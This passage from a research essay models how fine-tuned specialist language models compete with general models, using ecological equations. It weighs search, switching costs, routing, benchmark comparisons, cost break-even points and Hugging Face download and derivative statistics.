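Economics offers another explanation for variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) presents a game-theoretic model in which competitive markets favour diverse AI models. Raghavan tested the idea by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards correct answers that no other player gives. In this explanation, a model gains by differing from its rivals rather than by reaching users before them.

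### A specialist that suits only some slots

Few specialists could win every slot. Laufer and colleagues found, for example, that large base models tend to list many languages while their derivatives list one or a handful. Let *h* be the share of slots that suit the specialist, and suppose that people try it without knowing whether it suits their task. Its equation becomes

d*p*₁/d*t* = *c*₁*p*₁(*h* − *p*₁) − *mp*₁

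and it settles at

*p*₁ = *h* − *m*/*c*₁

In the example, the specialist's share of all slots is *h* − 0.5, where *h* is the fraction of slots that suit it. If 60% of slots suit the specialist, it holds 10% of all slots. If only half do, it dies out. The formula is the same as for habitat loss, because an unsuitable slot is as useless to the specialist as a destroyed patch. But the generalist can still use the unsuitable slots, and it holds about 76% of all slots when *h* is 0.6.

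Very few fine-tuned models suit half of the tasks people use AI for. On these numbers, a model for a single language or field of medicine should fall out of use even though it wins every suitable slot it reaches, because too many of the people who try it have tasks it doesn't suit.

### How search helps

People do not choose models at random, of course. A hub lets them filter by task and language and read the model cards. If search works so well that only people with suitable tasks try the specialist, the equation becomes

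d*p*₁/d*t* = *c*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁/*h*) − *mp*₁

and the result is

*p*₁ = *h*(1 − *m*/*c*₁)

With *h* at 0.3, the specialist now holds 0.15 of all slots, or half of those that suit it. Under random adoption it would have died out. The size of the niche affects how many slots the specialist holds, but no longer whether it survives. If only 1% of slots suited it, it would hold 0.5% of all slots. Very small niches are still risky, because the equations describe averages and leave out chance. If only twenty users need a model, it could die out because a few of them happen to abandon it.

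The specialist can survive even if search is imperfect. Let *a* be the share of adoption attempts that reach suitable slots, so *a* = *h* for random adoption and *a* = 1 for perfect search. The specialist then holds *h*(1 − *m*/(*ac*₁)) of the slots and survives if *a* is greater than *m*/*c*₁, which is 0.5 in the example. With *h* at 0.3, it holds about 11% of slots if 80% of attempts reach suitable ones, and 5% if 60% do.

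In practice, search on Hugging Face seems far from perfect. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 models from four families and found rarely downloaded fine-tunes that beat the popular ones. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best of these "hidden gems" scored 96.0% on a set of mathematics problems, against 83.2% for the best popular version, and cost the same to run. Over 90% of the gems had no documentation of the relevant performance, so someone reading their model cards would have had no reason to pick them.

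The problem may grow with each generation of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording indicated automatic generation. In the equations, a specialist disappears from use, however good it is, if it reaches suitable slots too slowly to replace its losses.

### The cost of switching

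In the original equations, the specialist also takes over a generalist's slot as soon as it arrives. In practice, a user who finds a better model may stay with the old one, because changing would mean rewriting prompts, repeating tests or setting up new hardware. Let *s* be the probability that a generalist's user switches after encountering a better specialist. It is the same quantity as the chance of eviction, *e*, in the ecological model, and it is lower when switching is harder.

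Suppose the generalist is already established when the specialist appears. It holds a share 1 − *m*/*c*₂ of the slots, or 87.5%, and 12.5% are empty. If every slot suits the specialist, it can settle in all the empty slots it reaches and a fraction *s* of the others. It gains slots faster than it loses them if

*m*/*c*₂ + *s*(1 − *m*/*c*₂) > *m*/*c*₁

With the example's rates, 0.125 + 0.875*s* must exceed 0.5, so *s* must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. If fewer than three in seven users are willing to switch, the specialist cannot get established, even though it is better in every slot. A specialist that spreads faster needs fewer willing users. If *c*₁ were 0.4 instead of 0.2, more than one in seven would be enough.

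Poor search and high switching costs make each other worse. When only a share *a* of attempts reach suitable slots, the left side of the condition is multiplied by *a*. *s* must then exceed 0.57 if *a* is 0.8, and 0.81 if *a* is 0.6.

Nobody has measured *s* for a specialist, but the market for general models shows that displacement can be quick. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined usage on OpenRouter after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, so in the terms of the equations, Claude 3.7 mostly displaced an occupant. But moving to the next version of the same product is probably about as easy as switching gets, especially through a marketplace that gives every model the same interface. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, its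 use grew rapidly with no visible drop in the use of similar models, which suggests that it mostly colonized new slots.

Users who stay put are harder to interpret. In April 2025, Fradkin noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained popular although it cost $3 per million tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Claude also scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its step-by-step reasoning mode, while Gemini scored 72.9%. Claude's users may have found switching too much trouble, or Claude may have been better for their own work than the benchmark suggested. In the equations, the first explanation would mean that *s* is low, and the second that the better competitor already holds the slot.

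### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If base models are released more often, specialists should decline before generalists do. This assumes that a release prompts some users to dismantle what they have and start again, which raises the loss rate for both kinds of model. As with disturbance in ecology, the specialist's share would then shrink while the generalist's grew, and at a loss rate of 0.2 the specialist would disappear. Evidence that specialists kept their share through several periods of frequent releases, or that generalists lost proportionally more, would count against the prediction.

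Such a test has to run for a long time, because at a loss rate of 0.25 the specialist cannot survive, but its use halves only about every 14 months in the late stages. The test also has to follow individual models, because a specialist that is repeatedly re-created could appear to persist even as each version is lost.

Specialists should also vanish from tasks on which the generalist is the better choice, because users would switch to the generalist. With the generalist in 87.5% of slots, the specialist would lose 70% of its slots a month to switching and 10% to abandonment, if these rates stayed constant, and there would be few empty slots to replace them. Its use would halve in less than a month. To survive, it would need a colonization rate above *c*₂²/*m*, which is 6.4, or 32 times its current rate. If switching were difficult or expensive, existing users would stay longer and slow the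 decline, so new users are better evidence. The prediction would be wrong if people kept adopting a specialist for a task long after a generalist had become better at it, with no disadvantage in price, speed or privacy.

Researchers would have to define "better" before looking at which models survived. Otherwise they could credit any surviving specialist with an unmeasured advantage, and no result could disprove the prediction.

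Making specialists easier to find and to switch to should raise their share. A hub could test the effect of easier discovery using a search method from Kahana and colleagues, which gives all the candidates the same questions and drops most of them after the first round. With about 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the best three or four in a family of hundreds. The hub could run this search on many families but publish the results for only half of them, picked at random. If the strong but little-used models in the published families gained no more users than those in the other families, poor discovery was not what kept their use low.

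Switching is harder to test, because people who use a marketplace such as OpenRouter may already be more willing to change models. A clearer test would be a service that suddenly made switching easier for all its customers. If they then moved from specialists to generalists on tasks that supposedly suited the specialists, both the prediction and the assumption that specialists win locally would fail.

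### Shared slots and routing

All of this assumes that a slot holds one model at a time. If a specialist and a generalist can share a slot without affecting each other, each spreads independently. In the example, the specialist would hold 50% of slots and the generalist 87.5%, with both present in about 44%. The trade-off would not be the reason they coexist.

Defining slots more narrowly accounts for some applications that use several models. For example, an application that uses one model to answer questions and Granite Guardian to check the answers has two tasks, and so two slots. The equations fail only when several models do the same task for the same user.

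Evidence is mixed on how common this is. Fradkin found that two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most but also relied heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models. But each app has many users, who may prefer different models, so it is better to treat it as many slots. Demirer and colleagues had data on individual firms using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms put over 90% of their use on a single model. They interpreted the rest as mainly experimentation.

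This is some evidence for the one-model assumption in general models. It is weaker evidence for specialists, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure during the study. A firm that also ran a fine-tuned model on its own servers would appear to use only one model.

Routing is a more serious problem. A router picks a model for each request, so an application can send routine requests to a cheap specialist and everything else to a generalist. OpenRouter also lets developers name a fallback model to take over under certain conditions. When a better specialist appears, a developer can move part of the traffic to it by changing a routing rule, without switching the whole application.

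Automatic routing could greatly help specialist models, since a good router would find the requests that suit them and remove most of the effort of switching. But a router that chooses from a short list of famous models would exclude them. Routing also affects how usage data should be read. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) points out that OpenRouter's figures include traffic that software assigned automatically, so higher use of a model does not always mean that more people chose it.

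### A generalist that keeps improving

The equations treat each species' abilities as fixed, but general models keep improving. Raman and colleagues studied ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points further a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding or creative writing, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more. The differences between developers' strengths first widened and then narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 50th shrank by 66%.

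However, these models did not become interchangeable. Raman and colleagues also calculated the effective number of models in use on OpenRouter, meaning the number of equally popular models that would give the same concentration of traffic. It grew 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, which counts against the idea that improvement leads everyone to the same model. But the study compared models from competing developers and did not single out fine-tuned derivatives, so the extra variety may consist largely of general models.

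As the generalist improves, it becomes good enough to win more of a specialist's slots, so the specialist's *h* shrinks. If *h* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a specialist that depends on random adoption drops from 10% of slots to none. With perfect search, it would drop from 30% to 20%.

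## Do specialists still beat general models on their own tasks?

In the equations, the specialist wins every slot that suits it. Whether real specialists do depends on what they are compared with. Developers usually compare a derivative with its own base, which shows whether the fine-tuning worked. A user who can run any model needs to know whether the derivative beats the best general model available, which may be much larger and a year newer. Many derivatives beat their base but not the best general model.

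### What fine-tuning changes

Some of the improvement from fine-tuning comes from learning to answer in the required format. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) fine-tuned small coding models to judge whether code was secure and return a verdict in a fixed format. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, went from 4.8% correct verdicts to 96.6%. But under a more lenient reading, 150 of the untuned model's 355 answers contained a verdict, and 148 of those were correct. The untuned model could already judge much of the code, but it rarely gave its verdict in a form that a program could use. A newer general model that follows instructions well would not have this problem.

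Fine-tuning can also teach a model a particular set of labels. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, trained an adapter for Qwen 3.5 27B on 78,358 examples to find sensitive or malicious documents. The labelling scheme has seven categories, such as credentials, medical records and safe documents, divided into 51 subcategories. Given the same instructions, the untuned base chose the right category 86.3% of the time but the right subcategory only 19.0% of the time, often because it made up a label that was not in the scheme. Tuning raised these figures to 95.0% and 48.2%. Dobrovolskyi concluded that the base could already tell the categories apart and that tuning mainly taught it to keep to the scheme.

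Models seem to take longer to learn a field's knowledge than its style. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models on German medical web pages and tested each at 18 points during training. They used continual pre-training, a kind of fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict ordinary text instead of imitating sample answers. Scores on open questions, which another AI model judged, reached 90% of their eventual improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice medical questions. Clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. The difference in speed was not quite statistically significant, but it is a reason to distrust evaluations that reward a model for writing in a medical style.

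Extra knowledge also helps less if an application can look things up. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared Google's general model Gemma with its medical derivative MedGemma, both with 27 billion weights. The models wrote conclusions for 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. When the models had only the title of each meta-analysis, a panel of AI judges gave MedGemma 2.17 out of 5 and Gemma 1.77. When both models received the abstracts of the underlying studies, the scores rose to 2.72 and 2.58, and the difference was not statistically significant. Human raters, who marked conclusions for only 20 of the meta-analyses, found no significant difference with or without the abstracts.

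The abstracts improved Gemma's score by 0.81 points, about twice as much as MedGemma's training had. A hospital that already has a good search system has less reason to switch to MedGemma.

### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and narrow training data does little to protect its ability to do them. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Zhao, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training*, measured it while turning Qwen3 models into a fitness specialist called FitOne. Continual pre-training lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's average on general tests from 67.9 to 66.2. They then trained it on worked examples and rewarded it for good answers, mixing in general material at both stages, and the average rose to 70.8. Forgetting is therefore avoidable, but a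 developer who tests only the target task may not notice it.

Other side effects are harder to predict. In an earlier study of German medicine, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 7 billion weights and one with 24 billion, then merged each with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. One of the smaller models, from Mistral, mixed languages in 12 of 216 answers before training and in 207 afterwards. The other, from Qwen, did not develop this problem. Both smaller models became more verbose, but they contradicted themselves less and made fewer overconfident statements.

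*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a derivative that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. When choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap was clearer when they had to decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon, where the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%. The general model was right in 368 cases that UltraMedical got wrong, and in all but one of these UltraMedical had called an ordinary word jargon. UltraMedical was also wrong more often than the general model when it was confident.

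Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal component contributed to the answers. Largely the same components mattered in both models, but the medical one gave more weight to those that favoured the answer "jargon". Reducing that weight closed the gap. The training had apparently made the model too likely to answer "jargon" without erasing any of its knowledge of medical words.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when the developer does not intend it.

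### Stronger bases often gain less

If fine-tuning mostly repairs weaknesses in the base model, it should help less as base models improve. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) provides the clearest test of this. The benchmark has a model run a metro ticket kiosk, finding routes, calculating fares, and handling closures and awkward requests. Hendriks fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models of four sizes on the same 600 examples, tested them on 238 other cases, and scored everything a program could check by rule.

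| Size of base (billions of weights) | Base score | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.2 | +7.0 |
| 4 | 89.3 | +2.0 |
| 9 | 89.4 | +1.7 |
| 27 | 92.3 | −0.9 |

The 27-billion-weight model had produced 540 of the 600 examples, so it was trained mostly on its own best answers and had little to learn from them. Limited memory also forced Hendriks to train it on shorter texts than those used for the other models. A different training method might have helped. But many developers make training data this way, by collecting good answers from a larger model, and training on such data is a poor way to outperform that larger model.

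The German medical models also benefited less from adaptation at the larger size. The adapted 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored about six points higher than its base on medical exams, and an AI judge preferred its answers two to one. The adapted 24-billion-weight model gained three points, but the judge preferred its base's answers. Doll and colleagues suspected that their merging method, which they had not adjusted for larger models, was part of the cause.

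FitOne is a counterexample. On one certification exam for fitness professionals, it beat Qwen3 by 5.2 points at 8 billion weights and by 6.5 points at 32 billion. On another, the gain shrank from 8.9 points to 5.5 but was still substantial. The paper's headline figures of 10.09% and 12.73% for the smaller model are relative increases. Zhao and colleagues prepared 30 billion tokens of fitness and general text, which probably contained much that even the larger base model had not learned well. Training on new information may still help at sizes where copying a larger model's answers no longer does.

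They also tested whether broad training in a field is better than tuning for one exam topic. With no topic-specific tuning, FitOne-8B beat a Qwen3-8B tuned for these topics on all six they tried, by between 0.7 and 7.6 points. Tuning FitOne for the topics improved it further. Both models are derivatives of the same base, so the comparison shows which kind of specialist is better, but not whether a coach should use a specialist at all.

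### Against the strongest general models

The security classifier beat four commercial models from 2025 (two Claude 4 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) by 15 to 20 points on 1,000 documents that Dobrovolskyi had generated for the test. The commercial models' main weakness was false alarms. They flagged between 22% and 63% of safe documents, while the classifier flagged 2%. But the untuned base model also beat all four, by at least six points, so tuning accounts for only 8.7 points of the classifier's lead. Dobrovolskyi gave all the models the same instructions instead of adapting them to each one.

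The specialist's lead over the best commercial model shrank to 7.4 points on 500 documents from public collections. Five of the six sources in this test had also supplied training data, though not the same documents. On those five together, the specialist beat Claude Sonnet 4 by about 14 points. The sixth source, a set of medical transcripts, was new to the specialist. It scored 82% there, while its own base model and the three commercial models in the test all scored 100%. It labelled the other 18 transcripts as personal information, which was the wrong category but still marked them as sensitive. The specialist's advantage holds for familiar kinds of document but may disappear for others.

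Some specialists also beat the general models of late 2026. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight coding model to write scripts that make calculations run faster on graphics processors. They used a conventional search program to find good scripts, trained the model on 108,594 examples, then rewarded it for scripts that gave correct results quickly. On 116 new tasks, 91% of its scripts were correct, against 64% for Claude Opus 5 and 9% for GPT-6 Astra. The result was both correct and more than ten times as fast as the compiler's default in 78% of its attempts, against 37% for Opus 5.

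However, the general models had a somewhat different job, because they had to write complete programs while the specialist used a compact format that Tang and colleagues had invented. In another test, all the models had to improve an existing script in that format, which only the specialist had practised. The specialist was right 92% of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra about 46%. Each attempt was also scored on its own, whereas a programmer would normally let a general model run its code, read the error messages and try again. That might narrow the gap, at a higher cost per script.

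The kiosk results are closer. Hendriks's tuned 4-billion-weight model scored 91.3 on the rule-checked measures, slightly above two versions of GPT-5.6 and level with GPT-5.4 at its highest effort. On a broader score that included the quality of its messages, it was about one point behind them. Several untuned open models with around 30 billion weights did better on both scores. Small differences here mean little, because changing only one Qwen model's run settings moved its score by 2.7 points.

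The table separates the gain over the specialist's own base from its position against the best other general model in the same study.

| Test | Specialist | Its own base | Best other general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security documents, own benchmark (Dobrovolskyi) | 95.0% | 86.3% | 79.9% |
| Security documents, public collections (Dobrovolskyi) | 93.8% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Writing GPU scripts (Tang and colleagues) | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
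| Improving GPU scripts (Tang and colleagues) | 92.0% | 8.1% | 45.8% |
| Metro kiosk, 4-billion-weight model (Hendriks) | 91.3 | 89.3 | 93.6 |
| Fitness exam, 32-billion-weight model (Zhao and colleagues) | 76.4 | 69.9 | 75.1 |
| Medical conclusions from memory, out of 5 (Ha and colleagues) | 2.17 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Medical conclusions with abstracts, out of 5 (Ha and colleagues) | 2.72 | 2.58 | 3.16 |

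FitOne's strongest rival in the fitness test was Qwen3.5-Flash, and the other commercial models tested, such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also cheaper versions. FitOne's narrow lead is therefore good evidence that it can compete with cheaper commercial models, but little evidence of how it compares with the most capable ones.

Specialists did worse than general models on a test covering several sciences. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, most of which depended on images such as spectra and microscope pictures. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science specialists 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialist 29.0%. All four specialists belonged to the Intern family, because few others could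 handle the images. Han and colleagues pointed out that the groups differed in size and training, so the result does not show that specialisation made the Intern models worse, though a scientist choosing a model would still have picked a general one.

Results in medicine are mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and the general ones consistently did better than the medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the specialists. MedGemma scored 5.9%, about the same as the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%, and both scores are too low to be of much use to a doctor. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on photographs of wounds that they had not seen before. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, and neither version of MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3.

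But a newer specialist beat leading general models at medical conversation. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), this derivative of Gemma 4 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard, a set of health conversations that frontier models find difficult. It scored 12 to 28 points higher than its base on two conversation benchmarks. It still trailed the proprietary models by 10 to 11 points on published clinical cases in its step-by-step reasoning mode, and by about 5 points on specialist board questions. Its base had trailed by similar amounts, so although the training made the model much better at discussing health with people, it apparently didn't improve its diagnosis of hard cases.

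In the *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians also preferred a specialised clinical tool. Without knowing which system had written each answer, they rated the tool more accurate, useful and complete than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, although another recent study had found general tools better than the same product on several measures. The tool is a full system built around a model, and its better sourcing may have come from the other parts. Its success therefore supports building products for doctors but is weak evidence for fine-tuning.

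Across these studies, specialists win most clearly when the output has a strict format, a program can check the answers, and the developer has many examples of the exact task. They tend to lose when the task needs broad reasoning about unfamiliar material. The premise that specialists win locally therefore holds for some slots, but these may be much narrower than a label such as "medicine" or "science" suggests, which corresponds to a small *h* in the equations.

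### Slots that a better general model cannot enter

A general model can be better at a task and still be unusable for it. The most common obstacle is private data. A company that scans documents for secrets would defeat the purpose by sending them to an outside service, and some military networks have no outside connection at all. Doll and colleagues say German hospitals need models they can run themselves because of data-protection rules. A software company may have similar worries about its source code.

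Memory also limits the choice of model. The compressed security classifier takes up about 17 gigabytes and runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. The tuned kiosk model takes up 2.6 gigabytes, while the 27-billion-weight version needs 16. A ticket machine with only 8 gigabytes of memory to spare could run the tuned model but not the larger one, even though the larger one scores higher.

Speed can matter too. The security classifier took about 4 seconds per document on local hardware, while the commercial models took 6 to 24 seconds. The classifier's untuned base model took about 40 seconds, perhaps because it wrote much longer answers. Tuning may therefore make a model fast enough for a job it could already do accurately enough.

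These obstacles rule out hosted models and very large ones, but not every general model. A hospital that cannot use GPT-6 can still run an open general model on its own server. The specialist then competes with the best open model that fits the hardware. For the security classifier, that would be something like its own base model, so the 8.7-point gain over the base is more relevant than the 15-point lead over Claude. For a kiosk with 16 gigabytes to spare, Hendriks's results favour the untuned 27-billion-weight model over the tuned small one.

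Where no general model can enter a slot, the specialist has no rival there and does not need the competition-colonization trade-off to survive.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Cost is a softer barrier, because a user can always decide to pay more. Suppose fine-tuning and testing a specialist costs *F*, each call to a general model costs *g*, and each call to the specialist costs *s*. (This *s* is a price, not the switching probability in the earlier equations.) If the two do the job equally well, the specialist recovers its cost after

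*N* = *F*/(*g* − *s*)

calls. With a tuning cost of $5,000 and a saving of $0.002 per call, *N* is 2.5 million. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which things matter.

The break-even volume depends partly on how long the specialist stays useful. If the developer expects to replace it after 12 months, it needs about 208,000 calls a month to break even. If a new generation of models makes it obsolete after six months, it needs about 417,000 a month. A price cut by the general model's provider also raises the break-even volume. If the cut reduces the saving to $0.001 per call, the specialist needs 5 million calls in total.

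If the developer also has to rent a server for $500 a month, the monthly volume needed rises to about 458,000 calls over a 12-month life, or 667,000 over six months. But if the specialist gets two more calls in every hundred right, and each mistake costs $0.10 to fix, it saves another $0.002 per call, which halves the number of calls needed.

Remaking a specialist may be cheaper than making it, because the developer already has the training examples and the tests. If the original costs $5,000, a replacement on a newer base costs $1,000, and each lasts six months, the two together need 3 million calls to break even, or 250,000 a month. That is only a fifth more than a single version would need if it lasted all year. Repeatedly remaking a specialist can therefore make economic sense even when no version lasts long. Collecting reliable examples and checking the result may cost much more than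 computing. Hendriks's nine training runs took 9.4 hours in total on one consumer graphics card.

At 100 letters a day, the clinic from the earlier example would need about 68 years to recover the $5,000 this way. But if the developer published the model and a thousand such clinics used it, together they would make the 2.5 million calls needed to break even in 25 days. This is an argument for sharing specialists on a hub, although each clinic would still have to find and test the model. The savings would also go to the clinics, not the developer.

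### Why companies customise open models

Large companies reach these volumes easily. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If each exchange or summary took one model call and saved $0.002, the first model would recover $5,000 in about a month and the second in ten days.

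A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China attributes the adoption of Chinese open-weight models to their low cost, the ability to customise them, and performance close to that of the best models. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

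This is good evidence that companies value being able to change a model, but it doesn't show that their customised versions beat the strongest general models. The chairs wanted the government to support American open models, so they had a reason to stress how attractive the Chinese ones were. Spending is also a poor guide to how much companies use a model, since Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

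DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months. An even better model could come out before DoorDash had finished the switch.

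## How fast do derivatives spread, and how long are they used?

DoorDash's six-month figure was one company's estimate for one kind of replacement. The equations need general rates for how quickly a model reaches new slots and how often users give it up. Nobody has measured either rate for derivatives as a group. Researchers have instead counted published models, downloads, citations and comments, each of which covers a different part of a model's life.

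### How many derivatives developers make

The best records are for Qwen. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. By August there were 151,448, according to Hugging Face's next report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Meta's had about 58,000.

The two Qwen totals don't quite match the growth rate given in the same passage, 180 to 210 new repositories a day during the first seven months of the year. Adding 38,000 between mid-March and the end of July would take about 280 a day. The March figure may have been a couple of months old when Hugging Face published it.

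Alibaba's own figure is much larger. In an emailed statement in August, it claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, as *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported. Alibaba also claimed over 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion for the year. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared the two sets of figures and noted that Hugging Face's cover only its own hub. Developers may have published many derivatives on ModelScope, Alibaba's separate platform.

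A looser definition could also explain part of the gap. Hugging Face noted in March that its count would rise from 113,000 to more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". Some of the extra models may be real derivatives whose publishers didn't name the parent properly, while others may be only loosely connected to Qwen.

Even an exact count of Qwen derivatives would show only how readily developers build on Qwen. A new derivative starts with no users except perhaps its developer, so it is more like a new species than a newly occupied patch. The count therefore doesn't measure the colonization rate or how many slots the derivatives hold.

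Alibaba releases Qwen models often, so the steady daily rate for the family could come from a series of short bursts, one after each release, rather than from developers continuing to build on the same model.

### A few models get most of the downloads

Developers make most of their fine-tunes from very few bases. In the data Bhandari and colleagues used to fit growth curves to base models, 52 of 4,121 bases accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models receiving 80%. Friedman found a similar pattern among the 3,000 most-downloaded models in a July 2026 snapshot, described in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The top ten received 24.8% of those models' downloads, and the top 100 received 53.4%.

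*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's internal download records, attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. In its March report, Hugging Face attributed the same percentage to the top 200 models. It cites the study elsewhere in the report, so it probably oversimplified the result.

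The share of models that hardly anyone downloads is also uncertain. In March, Hugging Face estimated that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. In August it put the share at 85.6% of 2.96 million models, according to The AI Wire's summary of that report, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That would leave about 426,000 models with 200 or more downloads, but Longpre and colleagues had already found 851,000 a year earlier. The counting methods must have differed, so the two percentages do not show a change over time.

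Most models attract almost no attention. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from 967,002 models that were at least six months old and at least about 300 megabytes in size. About 93% of them had fewer than two likes.

Wu and colleagues then studied the remaining 66,909 models to see what the popular ones had in common. They trained a program to separate the most-downloaded 10% from the bottom 80%, using 31 features such as the length of the model card, the number of code examples and the size of the files. None of the features measured how well the model worked, yet given one popular and one unpopular model, the program picked the popular one about 86% of the time.

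This fits the assumption that a model's ability to reach users is partly separate from its ability to do the task. It doesn't prove that better documentation brings more downloads, because developers may write longer cards for models that are already popular, and teams that document their work well may also make better models.

Early growth is a poor guide to how far a model will spread. From the first 20 days of downloads for DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese model from January 2025, Bhandari and colleagues predicted a total of 1.3 billion after 75 days, or about 17 million a day. The most-downloaded model in Friedman's snapshot was downloaded at about half that rate, so the forecast was almost certainly much too high. Bhandari and colleagues also found that developers hardly fine-tuned some of IBM's models at first but took them up several months later.

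### The accounts that repackage models

Many users get a model from someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues studied these intermediaries using weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, which removes many of the repeated requests that inflate the public figures. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

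Three groups that repackage models received more than 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, publishes compressed copies for LM Studio, a program that runs models on a personal computer. Among models less than a year old, it had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. The other two are comfy, which repackages models for generating images and video, and mlx-community, which converts models to run efficiently on Apple computers.

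In a sample of the most popular models, compressed (quantized) models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, models tuned with adapters or similar methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, and merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%.

One reason is that large models grew faster than the capacity of most people's computers. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 0.8 billion weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 0.33 billion to 0.41 billion, so a small number of very large models account for most of the increase in the mean.

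Model developers do little of the conversion work themselves. According to the AI Wire's summary, the August report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that programs such as LM Studio use, and Qwen had published only 54 of them. If Hugging Face included these conversions among the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, almost a fifth of those derivatives are existing models in a different format rather than new specialised models.

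Developers also make derivatives from copies published by intermediaries. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the August report. Many of the models made from Unsloth's copies descend indirectly from Qwen, so a count of only the models that name Qwen as their immediate parent would miss them.

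A model that needs a data centre suits only a small share of slots, and a compressed copy suits more. Repackaging therefore increases *h*, the share of suitable slots, for the models intermediaries choose. It also raises the colonization rate, because users can start the model in a few minutes without converting it themselves. If intermediaries mostly choose models that are already famous, they help the generalist more than the specialist. A good specialist that nobody converts may never reach people who run models on a laptop.

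### How long researchers keep adopting a model

The most detailed study of how long models stay in use, Trišović's *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. An AI model read the sentences around each citation and judged whether the paper only mentioned the cited model, used it unchanged, or changed its weights. The last two counted as adoption, and 22,504 papers qualified.

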